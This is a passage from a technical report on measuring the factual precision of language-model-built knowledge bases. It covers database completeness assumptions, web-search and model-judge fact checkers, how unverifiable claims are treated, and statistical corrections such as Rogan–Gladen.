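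### The partial completeness assumption

Under the partial completeness assumption, one listed object is enough to treat the list as complete. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *AMIE*, a program that learns rules from databases, because the program needed examples of false facts and the databases held only true ones. When an evaluator applies it to a generated triple, there are three possible results:

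- The database lists the same object, so the triple counts as true.
- It lists only other objects, so the triple counts as false.
- It lists no object, so the triple stays undecided.

For relations with a single object, such as birthplace, this removes c from the error formula, because if the database has an entry, that entry is the only correct answer. The score on the decided facts is then p·m + (1 − p)·f, which gives 72% for System A and 63% for System B. The systems are now in the right order, provided that each model is as accurate on the decided facts as on the rest. Both scores are still too low, because a true fact that the program fails to match now counts as false. If a model gives Curie's birthplace as "Poland" and the database has "Warsaw", the program needs data showing that Warsaw is in Poland to match them.

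For relations with several objects, c is the share of true objects listed in the non-empty entries. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) tested how often the assumption held in a December 2015 copy of Wikidata.

| Relation | Complete entries among those with at least one object |
|---|---|
| Place of birth | 100% |
| Country of citizenship | 95% |
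| Spouse | 88% |
| Alma mater | 80% |
| Brother | 57% |
| Child | 15% |

The 100% for birthplace is true by definition, since the study counted any entry with a birthplace as complete. For relations with several possible objects, three crowd workers searched a few web pages for more objects, and the study kept only unanimous answers, which were 55% of the total. The figure for children is probably based on very few people because, judging by the published numbers, only about 4% of the sample had a child in Wikidata.

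The study did not test awards, but they are probably among the worst cases because one person can have dozens. The small database of Razniewski and colleagues lists two of Marie Curie's 37 awards, so a model that correctly named all 37 would get a precision of only 5.4% against it.

Whether the assumption works also depends on the direction of the relation. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), it works for a person's citizenships but not for a country's citizens. A model may generate facts in either direction, so the evaluator should rewrite (Poland, citizen, Marie Curie) as (Marie Curie, citizenship, Poland) before checking it.

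### Completeness statements

A more cautious approach is to treat the database as complete only where someone has declared it to be. Razniewski and colleagues describe two kinds of declaration. One is a completeness assertion, which covers every fact that fits a pattern, such as all the students Marie Curie advised. If the database has this assertion and lists eight students, any other student the model names must be wrong, unless it is one of the eight under another name.

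A cardinality assertion gives only the true number of objects. If Curie received 37 awards and the database lists two, the evaluator can't determine whether an unlisted award is correct. But if a model names 40 different awards, at least three must be false, even though the evaluator can't tell which.

Wikidata editors can use "no value" statements to record, for example, that a person has no children. *Wikidata from a Research Perspective* (2019) describes COOL-WD, a tool that handles broader completeness statements. People write most such statements by hand, which limits how much of the database the statements can cover. The statements can also go out of date, such as when a living scientist wins another prize.

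Galárraga and colleagues tried to predict completeness with a program that learned rules from labelled examples. One rule was that a film with a listed producer probably has a complete list of directors. When the program predicted that a Wikidata entry was complete, it was right 96% of the time for citizenship, 79% for children and 38% for spouses. For spouses, it did no better than declaring every entry complete.

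Recoin, a tool discussed in *SQuIREL* (2026), compares an item with similar items and lists the relations the item probably lacks. An evaluator can use this to see where a fact's absence from the database is weak evidence that the fact is false, but not to show that a list of awards is complete. *LLMKE* suggests flagging Wikidata items for review when a model's answers differ greatly from the database. This could help editors find gaps, but an evaluator who used it to excuse the model's unmatched facts would be treating the model's own answers as evidence that they are correct.

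### How missing facts reorder models

Researchers faced the same problem in knowledge graph completion, the task of predicting missing links in a database of triples. They usually test a model by hiding some of the known facts and having it rank all entities as possible answers. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over the hidden answers, so an answer ranked first scores 1 and one ranked fifth scores 0.2.

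Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, asked a model which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included. The two hidden answers, swimming and sailing, both had rank 5 (the ranking skips other known answers, so they can tie), which gave a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 20%. The model ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping above them, and all four were part of the Games but missing from the answer list. After the team added these and two other missing sports to the list, the MRR rose to 82%.

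The paper also derives a formula for the effect. Let N be the number of true answers to a question, β the share of them that the database lacks, and ℓ the share that the model identifies. If none of these is too small, and the gaps are unrelated to the model's predictions, then:

MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

With N = 43 and β = 0.35, a model that identifies 70% of the answers has an MRR of about 0.19, and a perfect model only about 0.22. Random variation can easily hide such a small difference. By the paper's calculation, a test needs at least 1,140 questions to keep the risk of ranking two models wrongly below 5% if they identify 70% and 75% of the answers, and 28,500 if they are only one percentage point apart.

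If the gaps are related to the predictions, the scores are biased, and adding more questions doesn't reduce the bias. This can happen when someone has already used a similar model to fill the database, because the facts still missing are then the ones such models tend to miss. The comparison between Systems A and B has the same kind of bias, since c differs between them.

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts, where they knew every true fact. When they removed a quarter of the facts, some models that had outperformed others on the full data scored below them on the incomplete data. Measures that put less weight on the top ranks reduced this problem, but they need ranked answers, and a crawl produces only a list of triples.

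Another option is to wait for the database to grow. *AMIE* generated predictions from an older version of the YAGO database and looked them up in a newer one. This can confirm some facts that were missing at first, but additions to a database can be as uneven as its original contents. *AMIE* therefore also checked samples of the remaining predictions by hand against Wikipedia. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) likewise has people label predictions that are missing from the database and that the model made with at least 80% confidence.

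### WD-KNOWN and recall at a fixed precision

Veseli and colleagues used Wikidata to check facts it already contained and human judges to check new ones. Their first study tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, and introduced the benchmark WD-KNOWN. WD-KNOWN has 3.99 million facts about 2.96 million subjects, which the team sampled at random from Wikidata for 41 relations. The part of LAMA that covers the same relations has only 34,039 facts.

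People who build databases usually need high precision, so the main measure was recall at 90% precision. The evaluator accepts the model's answers in order of confidence, highest first, until precision would fall below 90%. For example, suppose each of 1,000 questions has one correct answer, and 360 of the model's 400 most confident answers are right. If accepting any more would push precision below 90%, the model's recall at 90% precision is 360/1,000, or 36%.

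BERT did much worse on WD-KNOWN than on LAMA. Its recall at 90% precision fell from 86% to 3% for the producers of goods and from 60% to 1% for capitals, but only from 68% to 61% for native languages. WD-KNOWN's more obscure subjects are probably only part of the reason. About 47% of its facts have objects of more than one token (a word or piece of a word), which LAMA excluded and BERT couldn't produce in this test.

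A follow-up, *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023), found that average precision without a confidence threshold was 53% for GPT-3, 49% for GPT-4 and 28% for ChatGPT. The paper applied a threshold only to GPT-3, because OpenAI did not give direct access to the other models' probabilities. It reported the share of answers accepted, which would be 40% in the example above instead of 36%.

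| Relation | GPT-3 at 95% precision | GPT-3 at 90% | BERT at 95% | BERT at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a written work | 69% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Native language | 22% | 70% | 43% | 58% |
| Spoken language | 1% | 47% | 0% | 24% |
| Capital | 19% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| Citizenship | 1% | 24% | 2% | 3% |
| Instrument played | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These scores depend on the partial completeness assumption, under which any answer outside Wikidata's list of objects counts as false. The scores for instruments may therefore be too low. If Wikidata lists only the piano for someone who also plays the organ, the answer "organ" counts as an error.

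To estimate how many new facts GPT-3 could contribute, the team asked it about subjects for which Wikidata had no value and kept the confident answers. People then checked 800 of these by searching the web. The team concluded that GPT-3 could add 27.2 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision, or about 24.5 million true facts and 2.7 million false ones. The estimated cost was $168,000.

The language of written works accounts for 18.2 million of these facts, and together with native and spoken languages it makes up 96% of them. These relations also largely determine the 90% figure. The unweighted average over the 16 relations is 74%, with only 24% for owners and 14% for capitals.

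The judges' standard was also lenient, because answers rated "likely" counted as true. Under a similar rule in the BERT study, 82% of the new native-language answers counted as true, although the judges had found evidence for only 48%. A person's name often suggests a native language, so a judge may make the same guess as the model.

The LM-KBC challenge, a contest in completing triples with language models, continues this line of work with newer models than BERT and GPT-3. In 2025, entrants had to use Qwen3 8B, a small open model, without extra training or web search. One team's paper, *Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025), had the model rate each of its own answers three times from 0 to 100 and kept those with an average of at least 50. On 100 questions, precision rose from 10.1% to 43.8%, while recall fell only from 31.0% to 30.5%.

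How the program extracted answers from the model's text also had a large effect. It normally searched for capitalised words and numbers, and if it found none, it asked the model to pick out an answer. Without this second step or the rating filter, precision was 26.8% instead of 10.1%, and recall was 30.0%.

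## Checking facts with web search and a language-model judge

The web covers far more than any database, so an automatic check can search it for evidence about each generated fact. It must then decide whether the evidence supports the fact. The search terms, the amount of text and the method of deciding all affect which mistakes the check makes.

### Looking for the object in a search result

Cohen and colleagues used a very simple check for the facts that their crawl extracted from GPT-3. For the triple (Alan Turing, educated at, King's College), it works as follows:

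1. The program searches Google for the subject and relation, "Alan Turing educated at".
2. It keeps the first 40 words of the result, ignoring links and formatting code. These words usually come from Google's answer box or a summary of the first result.
3. If "King's College" appears in them, the triple counts as true. Otherwise it counts as false.

The query omits the object, so the search results don't depend on the model's answer, and a wrong object is fairly unlikely to appear in them by accident. But the check has no label for unverifiable facts, so a fact gets the same verdict whether the search results contradict it or contain nothing about it. In the main test set, people also checked all facts from the first round of expansion and a random 20% from the second.

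### Asking another model to read the evidence

For GPTKB, Hu and colleagues replaced string matching with a language-model judge:

1. The program searches for the subject and object together, such as "Vannevar Bush MIT".
2. It keeps the top five snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows for each page.
3. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, compares the triple with the snippets and labels it entailed, plausible, implausible or false.

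A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. The judge should assess only entailment, without using its own knowledge of the subject. Unlike a string match, it can recognise that "NBA" and "National Basketball Association" are the same thing.

The team considered entailment a solved problem for language models because older models had already scored 92% on a standard test in 2020, about the limit given the errors in the test's labels. But that test uses pairs of short sentences, and five snippets that may concern different people with the same name are probably harder to judge.

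### Splitting long texts into claims

Checkers for longer texts must first split the text into atomic claims. They then search for evidence on each claim and have a model compare the claim with the evidence. FActScore (2023) established this procedure for biographies, using Wikipedia as evidence and labeling each claim either supported or not supported. SAFE (2024) used Google Search instead. It also rewrote vague claims, so that "she won the prize" might become "Marie Curie won the prize", and discarded claims irrelevant to the question.

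VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, leaving out opinions and advice. The checker in *FactBench* by Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also extracts only such claims, using several steps, and refines its search query over five rounds. It labels a claim "undecidable" if the search results are inconclusive.

Splitting answers into claims seems to cause few errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented the answer, 13 were unclear without the surrounding text, and the model missed three other claims.

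The choice of claims is less stable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two different lists may both be faithful to the text but can still lead to different scores.

### How true facts fail and false facts pass

A check can reject or fail to confirm a true fact for several reasons:

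- **Wording.** The check of Cohen and colleagues rejected "National Basketball Association (NBA)" as the league of the Boston Celtics, but accepted it without "(NBA)". It also rejected the United Kingdom as the country of Marble Arch, a London landmark, but accepted England.
- **Poor search.** The relevant sentence may come after the first 40 words or on the sixth page of the results.
- **Missing pages.** The evidence may be offline, behind a paywall or on a page that blocks automated visitors.
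- **Missing context.** Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a claim that two graphics cards have a "relatively small" difference in memory bandwidth. Checking it requires both figures and a sense of what counts as small.

A false fact can pass because of:

- **Loose matching.** GPT-3 stated that computer science was named after Alan Turing. If the search result calls Turing a founder of the field, it contains the right string and the claim passes. Searching for subject and object together may make such coincidences more common, since it favours pages that mention both for any reason.
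- **Confused namesakes.** GPT-4.1 generated facts about a British Army officer called John Stewart who died in 1811 and apparently never existed. A search will find real people called John Stewart, and some of the facts may fit one of them.
- **Repeated errors.** The model may have learned a falsehood from the same web page that the search returns.

Generated text on the web could add to the last problem. In their *LLMpedia* audit, Saeed and Razniewski score websites from 0 to 100 and fetch only those that score at least 60. Unlisted .org sites get 70 by default. GPTKB's website has a .org address, so one model's output could in principle serve as evidence for another's.

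Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can partly cancel out in an average, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to be equal. For example, when Cohen and colleagues audited their check, they found many more true facts among the rejected triples than false ones among the accepted triples. The next section uses those error rates to correct the score.

### Results for GPTKB

The original GPTKB came from GPT-4o-mini, and GPTKB v1.5 from the larger GPT-4.1. Both machine checks used 1,000 triples, and people also judged 100 triples from v1.5.

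| Verdict | GPTKB, by machine | GPTKB v1.5, by machine | GPTKB v1.5, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 75% |
| Plausible or undecided | 61% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Implausible | 1% | not used | not used |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 14% |

The first column is hard to interpret mainly because 61% of the triples were judged "plausible", meaning the snippets neither confirmed nor contradicted them. In this report's terms, these triples are unverifiable. If all the verdicts are right and "implausible" means false, GPTKB's precision could be anywhere from 31% to 92%. In *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues later wrote that an estimated 60% or more of its triples were hallucinations. They seem to have counted the plausible triples as false, which the original check doesn't justify.

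It is unclear why this category shrank from 61% to 5% in the second version. The stronger model may have produced facts that are easier to check. The later paper describes its method only as similar to the earlier one, so a change in the judging could also have contributed.

Hu and colleagues also compared three models on collections of about 20,000 entities each. The web check confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The order is believable, but Llama 3.1 70B was also the judge. If it sometimes relied on its training instead of the snippets, it may have confirmed too many of its own triples.

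Some errors in such a collection originate outside the model. In *Mining the Mind*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined 50 triples from GPTKB v1.5 that they couldn't confirm. In nine of them, the subject did not exist, was ambiguous or was very obscure. Another nine had a dubious relation, probably because the clustering program had merged distinct relations. For example, one triple gave the television series Connections' identifier in an online film database as its "method". The remaining 32 had a wrong object, usually one taken from a related entity. A search on subject and object may be particularly likely to miss these errors, since many pages mention related entities together.

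### Why matching averages are not enough

The machine and the human assessors found almost the same share of true triples in GPTKB v1.5 (75.5% and 75%, respectively). Some of this closeness is luck, because the hand check used a sample of 100, which has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. Its result is also compatible with a true share of 68% or 82%. The shares of false triples differ more (19.5% and 14%), but chance could explain that too.

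Even with large samples, equal averages would not show that the machine judges individual facts correctly. A machine and a person could each call 75 of the same 100 facts true but disagree about which 75.

| | Full agreement | Least possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it true | 75 | 50 |
| Only the machine calls it true | 0 | 25 |
| Only the person calls it true | 0 | 25 |
| Both call it false | 25 | 0 |
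| Same verdict | 100% | 50% |

In the last column, the machine rejects only facts that the person accepts. A machine that labeled a random 75% of the facts true would agree with the person more often, on about 62.5% of the facts (0.75² + 0.25²).

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, adjusts for this chance agreement. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then:

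κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for the first column and −0.33 for the second. Calculating it requires both judges' labels for the same facts and published figures for how often each pair of verdicts occurred. For GPTKB v1.5, only the totals are public.

This matters less if the goal is only an overall precision figure for one collection. It matters a lot for deleting false triples, because a machine like the one in the second column would delete 25 true facts and keep every false one. It also matters for comparisons, since errors that cancel out across the whole collection may not cancel out among obscure entities or in another model's output.

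### How often checkers and people agree

Recent studies that compared verdicts claim by claim got mixed results. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. The two people agreed with each other on 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50), and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of the claims they agreed on (kappa 0.65). VeriScore's figure is probably higher because those claims were easier.

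Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found much weaker agreement on scientific claims, with human judges and VeriScore agreeing on 69% of them (kappa 0.27). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58%. Even this result may overstate VeriScore's accuracy, because the judges mainly used the search snippets that VeriScore had found, so they probably missed any evidence that its search missed.

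The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the measured precision of most models' biographies fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Minor scoring rules can have even larger effects. One model in the study often gave answers with no checkable claims, and each such answer counted as zero precision. Its score on one test was 10.1% with those answers included and 78.1% without them.

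*ElementCheck* (2026) shows that a checker can be consistent without being accurate. The checker's results barely changed across three runs on the same sentences, but its balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, was about 71.5% with two labels and 53.3% with three. Guessing would give 50% and 33%.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested checkers without human verdicts by adding errors to correct answers in four steps, for example by changing the date of the US Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August. A good checker should give each version a lower score than the one before. Methods that split the answers into claims tracked the added errors better than models that judged the whole answer at once. However, the checkers had the correct answer to compare with, so these results are only weak evidence of how well they would search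 the web.

Human labels are also imperfect. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims about the news agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.39. One difficult claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts can reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on claims with known answers, hidden among claims from AI-written research reports in the experts' own fields. The experts judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so by that ratio the experts must have missed roughly a quarter to a half of the errors.

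The human labelers' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence and arguments from increasingly capable checkers. This suggests that people should see a checker's evidence when they label difficult facts, although they may then repeat its mistakes. The team's best checker, which reads whole documents, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the resulting benchmark. That comparison may favour it somewhat, because similar checkers helped revise the benchmark's labels.

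### Facts that the evidence does not settle

The audit of *LLMpedia*, the collection of model-written encyclopedia articles by Saeed and Razniewski, shows how much depends on the unverifiable facts. It took a random 1,000 of the roughly one million articles by GPT-5 mini and checked them as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, extracts up to ten atomic claims from each article.
2. The program retrieves evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's claims can't influence the search. The first source is the subject's full Wikipedia article.
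3. GPT-4.1 nano labels each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient, which corresponds to true, false or unverifiable.

The judge may label a claim false only if the evidence contradicts it. If the article gives 1920 as the year a school opened and Wikipedia gives 1850, the claim is false. If Wikipedia gives no date, the claim is unverifiable. When the judge's explanation for a false verdict contained a phrase such as "does not mention", the program changed the verdict to unverifiable. This affected 2.3% of the claims first labelled false.

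Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the 1,000 subjects. On those, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable (the figures add up to 100.1% because of rounding). These numbers can produce two very different scores:

true rate = 68.4 / 100 = 68.4%

precision among decided facts = 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2) = 98.3%

The paper's own figure for precision among decided facts is 97.1% because it averages precision across articles, so each article counts equally, however many decided claims it has.

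If every verdict is right, the true precision is between about 68% and 99%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

| Share of unverifiable claims that are true | Precision of all claims |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 100% | 99% |

Using 98.3% as the precision of all claims assumes that unverifiable claims are true about as often as decided ones. This is doubtful, because true claims are usually much easier to confirm than false ones are to refute. A biography may list the prizes a scientist won but not those the scientist didn't win, so an invented prize is likely to be judged unverifiable. A wrong birth year is easier to refute because a person has only one birth year.

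Two imaginary sets of 1,000 claims show how large the effect can be.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 850 | 980 |
| False claims | 150 | 20 |
| True claims confirmed | 680 | 680 |
| False claims refuted | 12 | 12 |
| Unverifiable but true | 170 | 300 |
| Unverifiable and false | 138 | 8 |

Both sets have a true rate of 68%, a false rate of 1.2% and a precision among decided facts of 98.3%, which nearly match the *LLMpedia* results. Yet the real precision is 85% in Set A and 98% in Set B. Only more evidence about the unverifiable claims can distinguish the sets, since larger samples would show the same rates.

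The verdicts are another source of uncertainty. One person reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of the "true" verdicts, 81.8% of the "false" ones and 93.9% of the "unverifiable" ones. The reviewer saw the judge's verdict and the same evidence, so this tests how well the judge read the evidence, not whether the claims were true. The published numbers are also inconsistent, because agreeing with 81.8% of the 33 "false" verdicts means labelling at least 27 claims false, but the paper reports that the reviewer labelled only 24 false in total.

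Checking another source can reduce the share of unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski describe an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of its ten claims and left six unverified, while other websites supported five of those six. The meeting is well documented, so the result may not hold for obscure subjects. For claims that remain unverified, an evaluator can try to check a random sample by hand and use the share that are true to estimate a row in the table above.

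Fatahi Bayat and colleagues instead count each undecidable claim as half an error. This is convenient for ranking prompts, which was their purpose, but in an estimate of precision it amounts to assuming that half of the undecidable claims are true.

### Deeper layers and subjects without a Wikipedia article

The unverifiable share grew steadily with distance from the starting subject. The table covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

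| Layer | Subjects on Wikipedia | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Layer 1 has only ten subjects, but the later layers have between 102 and 184 each. The main paper concludes that the model did not assert more falsehoods at greater depth and that the evidence did not cover the model's knowledge. The table can't establish this, because Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects are probably shorter, which would leave more true claims unconfirmed but also more false claims unrefuted. A later paper on the same project more carefully describes the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination".

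Ghosh and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy with depth in GPTKB v1.5, where they checked 100 triples from most layers. With samples of that size, they could have missed a decline of several points, but probably not one of nearly 30. The searches may explain part of the difference. The GPTKB method searches for each triple separately, while *LLMpedia* uses one search per subject and may not retrieve a page that mentions the claim. The models and the kinds of facts also differed.

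For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, the *LLMpedia* program searched other websites, mainly encyclopedias, government sites, publishers and news agencies. It found usable evidence for 311 of them. Of the claims about these 311 subjects, 57.6% were true, 0.6% false and 41.8% unverifiable. These percentages exclude the other 122 subjects, which are probably the hardest to check. If all their claims count as unverifiable, the share of true claims across all 433 subjects falls to about 41%.

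The same calculation for all 1,000 subjects gives a true rate of about 57% and a false rate of about 0.9%, so the precision of the whole sample is between roughly 57% and 99%. The evidence is Wikipedia for subjects that have an article there and other websites for the rest. The better-known figure of 68.4% applies only to the better-documented part of the collection.

### Does this show that MMLU scores are too optimistic?

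MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a popular multiple-choice test on academic and professional subjects. Leading models have scored around 90% on it since about 2024. Saeed and Razniewski point out that GPT-5 mini's true rate of 68.4% is more than 21 points lower, and conclude that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are in long texts. Ghosh and colleagues similarly contrast GPT-4.1's MMLU score of 90.2% with the 75% accuracy of its triples.

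The gap between the model's MMLU accuracy and the true rate in *LLMpedia* depends almost entirely on how one counts the unverifiable claims. Every MMLU answer can be marked right or wrong with an answer key, but in *LLMpedia*, a claim that nobody can check lowers the true rate as much as a false one. Comparing errors instead would reverse the conclusion, since about 10% of MMLU answers are wrong but the audit found only 1.2% of claims to be false. Neither comparison is fair. The share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, which includes the MMLU accuracy of 90%, so one can't tell from the audit whether the model's claims are less accurate than its test answers.

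The evidence from GPTKB v1.5 is stronger because few of its triples were unverifiable. According to the machine check, 19.5% were false, so precision could be at most 80.5% even if all the undecided triples were true. In the hand check, 14% were false, which limits precision to 86%, or to about 93% after allowing for sampling error, since the check covered only 100 triples. The collection therefore probably has an error rate above 10%, provided that the machine judge didn't reject too many true facts. Some of those errors come from clustering the relations, not from GPT-4.1.

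Even a precise figure for the triples would measure something different from MMLU. An MMLU question includes the correct answer among four options, so a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4.1 either knew an answer or guessed at random, a score of 90.2% would mean that it knew about 87% of the answers. In a crawl, the model has to produce the object itself, usually from far more than four possibilities.

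The subjects differ as well. MMLU uses preselected exam questions, many of which require reasoning as well as memory. A crawl follows links to minor officials, local railway stations and other subjects that no exam would cover, but the model can choose which facts to state about them. It is hard to predict which of these differences matters most.

A fairer test would use the same facts in both formats. An evaluator could take a few hundred facts with known answers about a crawl's subjects, ask about each one with and without four answer options, and compare both scores with the precision of what the model states unprompted. The difference between the two scores would show the effect of the answer options, and comparing the four-option score with the score on ordinary MMLU questions would show the effect of the subjects.

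## Correcting an automatic check with a hand-labelled sample

An evaluator can run an automatic check on thousands of facts, but the check makes mistakes. People can usually judge only a few hundred. If they label a sample of the checked facts, the evaluator can estimate how often the check is wrong and correct the score. The corrected score depends on which error rates the evaluator treats as constant.

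### The audit of the Google-based check

Cohen and colleagues audited their automatic check, which looks for a fact's object in a Google search result. They judged 500 accepted and 500 rejected facts by hand and found that 4.1% of the accepted facts were false and 22% of the rejected facts were true. (4.1% of 500 is 20.5 facts, so one of these numbers must be slightly off.) They concluded that their precision figures were possibly too low.

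Of the facts the check accepts, 4.1% are false, and of those it rejects, 22% are true. If it accepts 90 of 100 facts, about 3.7 of the accepted facts would be false and 2.2 of the rejected ones would be true. The score would then be slightly too high, even though 22% is much more than 4.1%, because the check accepts far more facts than it rejects.

Let a be the share of facts that the check accepts. If the audit's rates hold for any set of facts, then:

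precision = 0.959a + 0.22(1 − a)

By this formula, the check underestimates precision when it accepts less than about 84% of the facts and overestimates it above that.

The audit mixed facts from two systems, the simple greedy crawl and the full LMCRAWL method. On the main test set, after two rounds of expansion, the formula raises the greedy crawl's published precision from 43.4% to 54.1% and LMCRAWL's from 82.0% to 82.6%.

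This is only an illustration. People had judged about 30% of the facts in each graph, so the published figures already include part of the correction.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The share of rejected facts that are true can't be the same for every system. If a system never makes a mistake, all of its rejected facts are true, yet the formula above would give it a precision of at most 95.9%.

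Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published an alternative in 1978 for medical screening tests. It treats two other rates as constant. Sensitivity is the share of true facts that the check accepts, and specificity is the share of false facts that it rejects. Then:

precision = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula used earlier for a database with gaps, with sensitivity in place of c·m and 1 − specificity in place of f.

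The audit doesn't give these rates directly, because the team chose to sample equal numbers of accepted and rejected facts. We also need to know what share of the whole pool the check had accepted. Assume for illustration that it was 60%. A pool of 1,000 facts would then look like this:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 575 | 25 | 600 |
| Rejected | 88 | 312 | 400 |
| Total | 663 | 337 | 1,000 |

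Sensitivity is about 87% and specificity about 93%. The table below applies both these rates and those implied by other assumptions about the pool to the two systems.

| Method | Greedy crawl | LMCRAWL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.4% | 82.0% | 38.6 |
| Constant shares of true facts among accepted and rejected | 54.1% | 82.6% | 28.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 50% of pool accepted | 50.3% | 100.9% | 50.6 |
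| Rogan–Gladen, 60% of pool accepted | 45.4% | 94.0% | 48.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 70% of pool accepted | 40.5% | 88.7% | 48.2 |

The same audit can therefore narrow the gap between the systems by ten points or widen it by ten. A precision of 100.9% is impossible, so at least one assumption behind that row must be wrong. The team's conclusion is plausible for LMCRAWL, but the underestimate could be less than one point or about twelve. For the greedy crawl, it is uncertain whether the automatic check underestimates or overestimates precision.

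The paper reports only the combined rates for both systems, so labelling a sample of 50 rejected LMCRAWL facts would help to decide between the corrections. If the audit's rates are constant, 22% of LMCRAWL's rejected facts are true, and we would expect 11 true facts in the sample. Under the Rogan–Gladen correction with 60% of the pool accepted, about 69% are true, and we would expect about 35.

### Why error rates don't carry over

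The Rogan–Gladen correction works well if two collections differ only in how many errors they contain. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, created three versions of the YAGO database by replacing entities in 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts, then asked language models to judge the facts from memory. In all three versions, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 37% or 38% of the true facts and rejected 99% of the false ones.

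Its error rates varied much more across collections with different kinds of facts. NELL consists mainly of sports facts, and DBpedia of facts extracted from Wikipedia. FactBench contains artificial errors. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues.

| Collection | True precision | Share accepted by DeepSeek-V3 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
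| NELL | 91% | 78% | 82% | 65% |
| DBpedia | 85% | 47% | 52% | 82% |
| FactBench | 28% | 24% | 69% | 94% |

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the automatic check's estimate for DBpedia from 47% to the true value of 85% when it uses the check's error rates on DBpedia. With error rates from FactBench it gives 65%, and with those from NELL it gives 26%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 47%.

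Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that apparent gap to 33 points (95% interval: 19 to 49).

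The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Since the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, a small J greatly magnifies any error in the numerator.

Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J for comparisons. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, for example, the difference in J was compatible with zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma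 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

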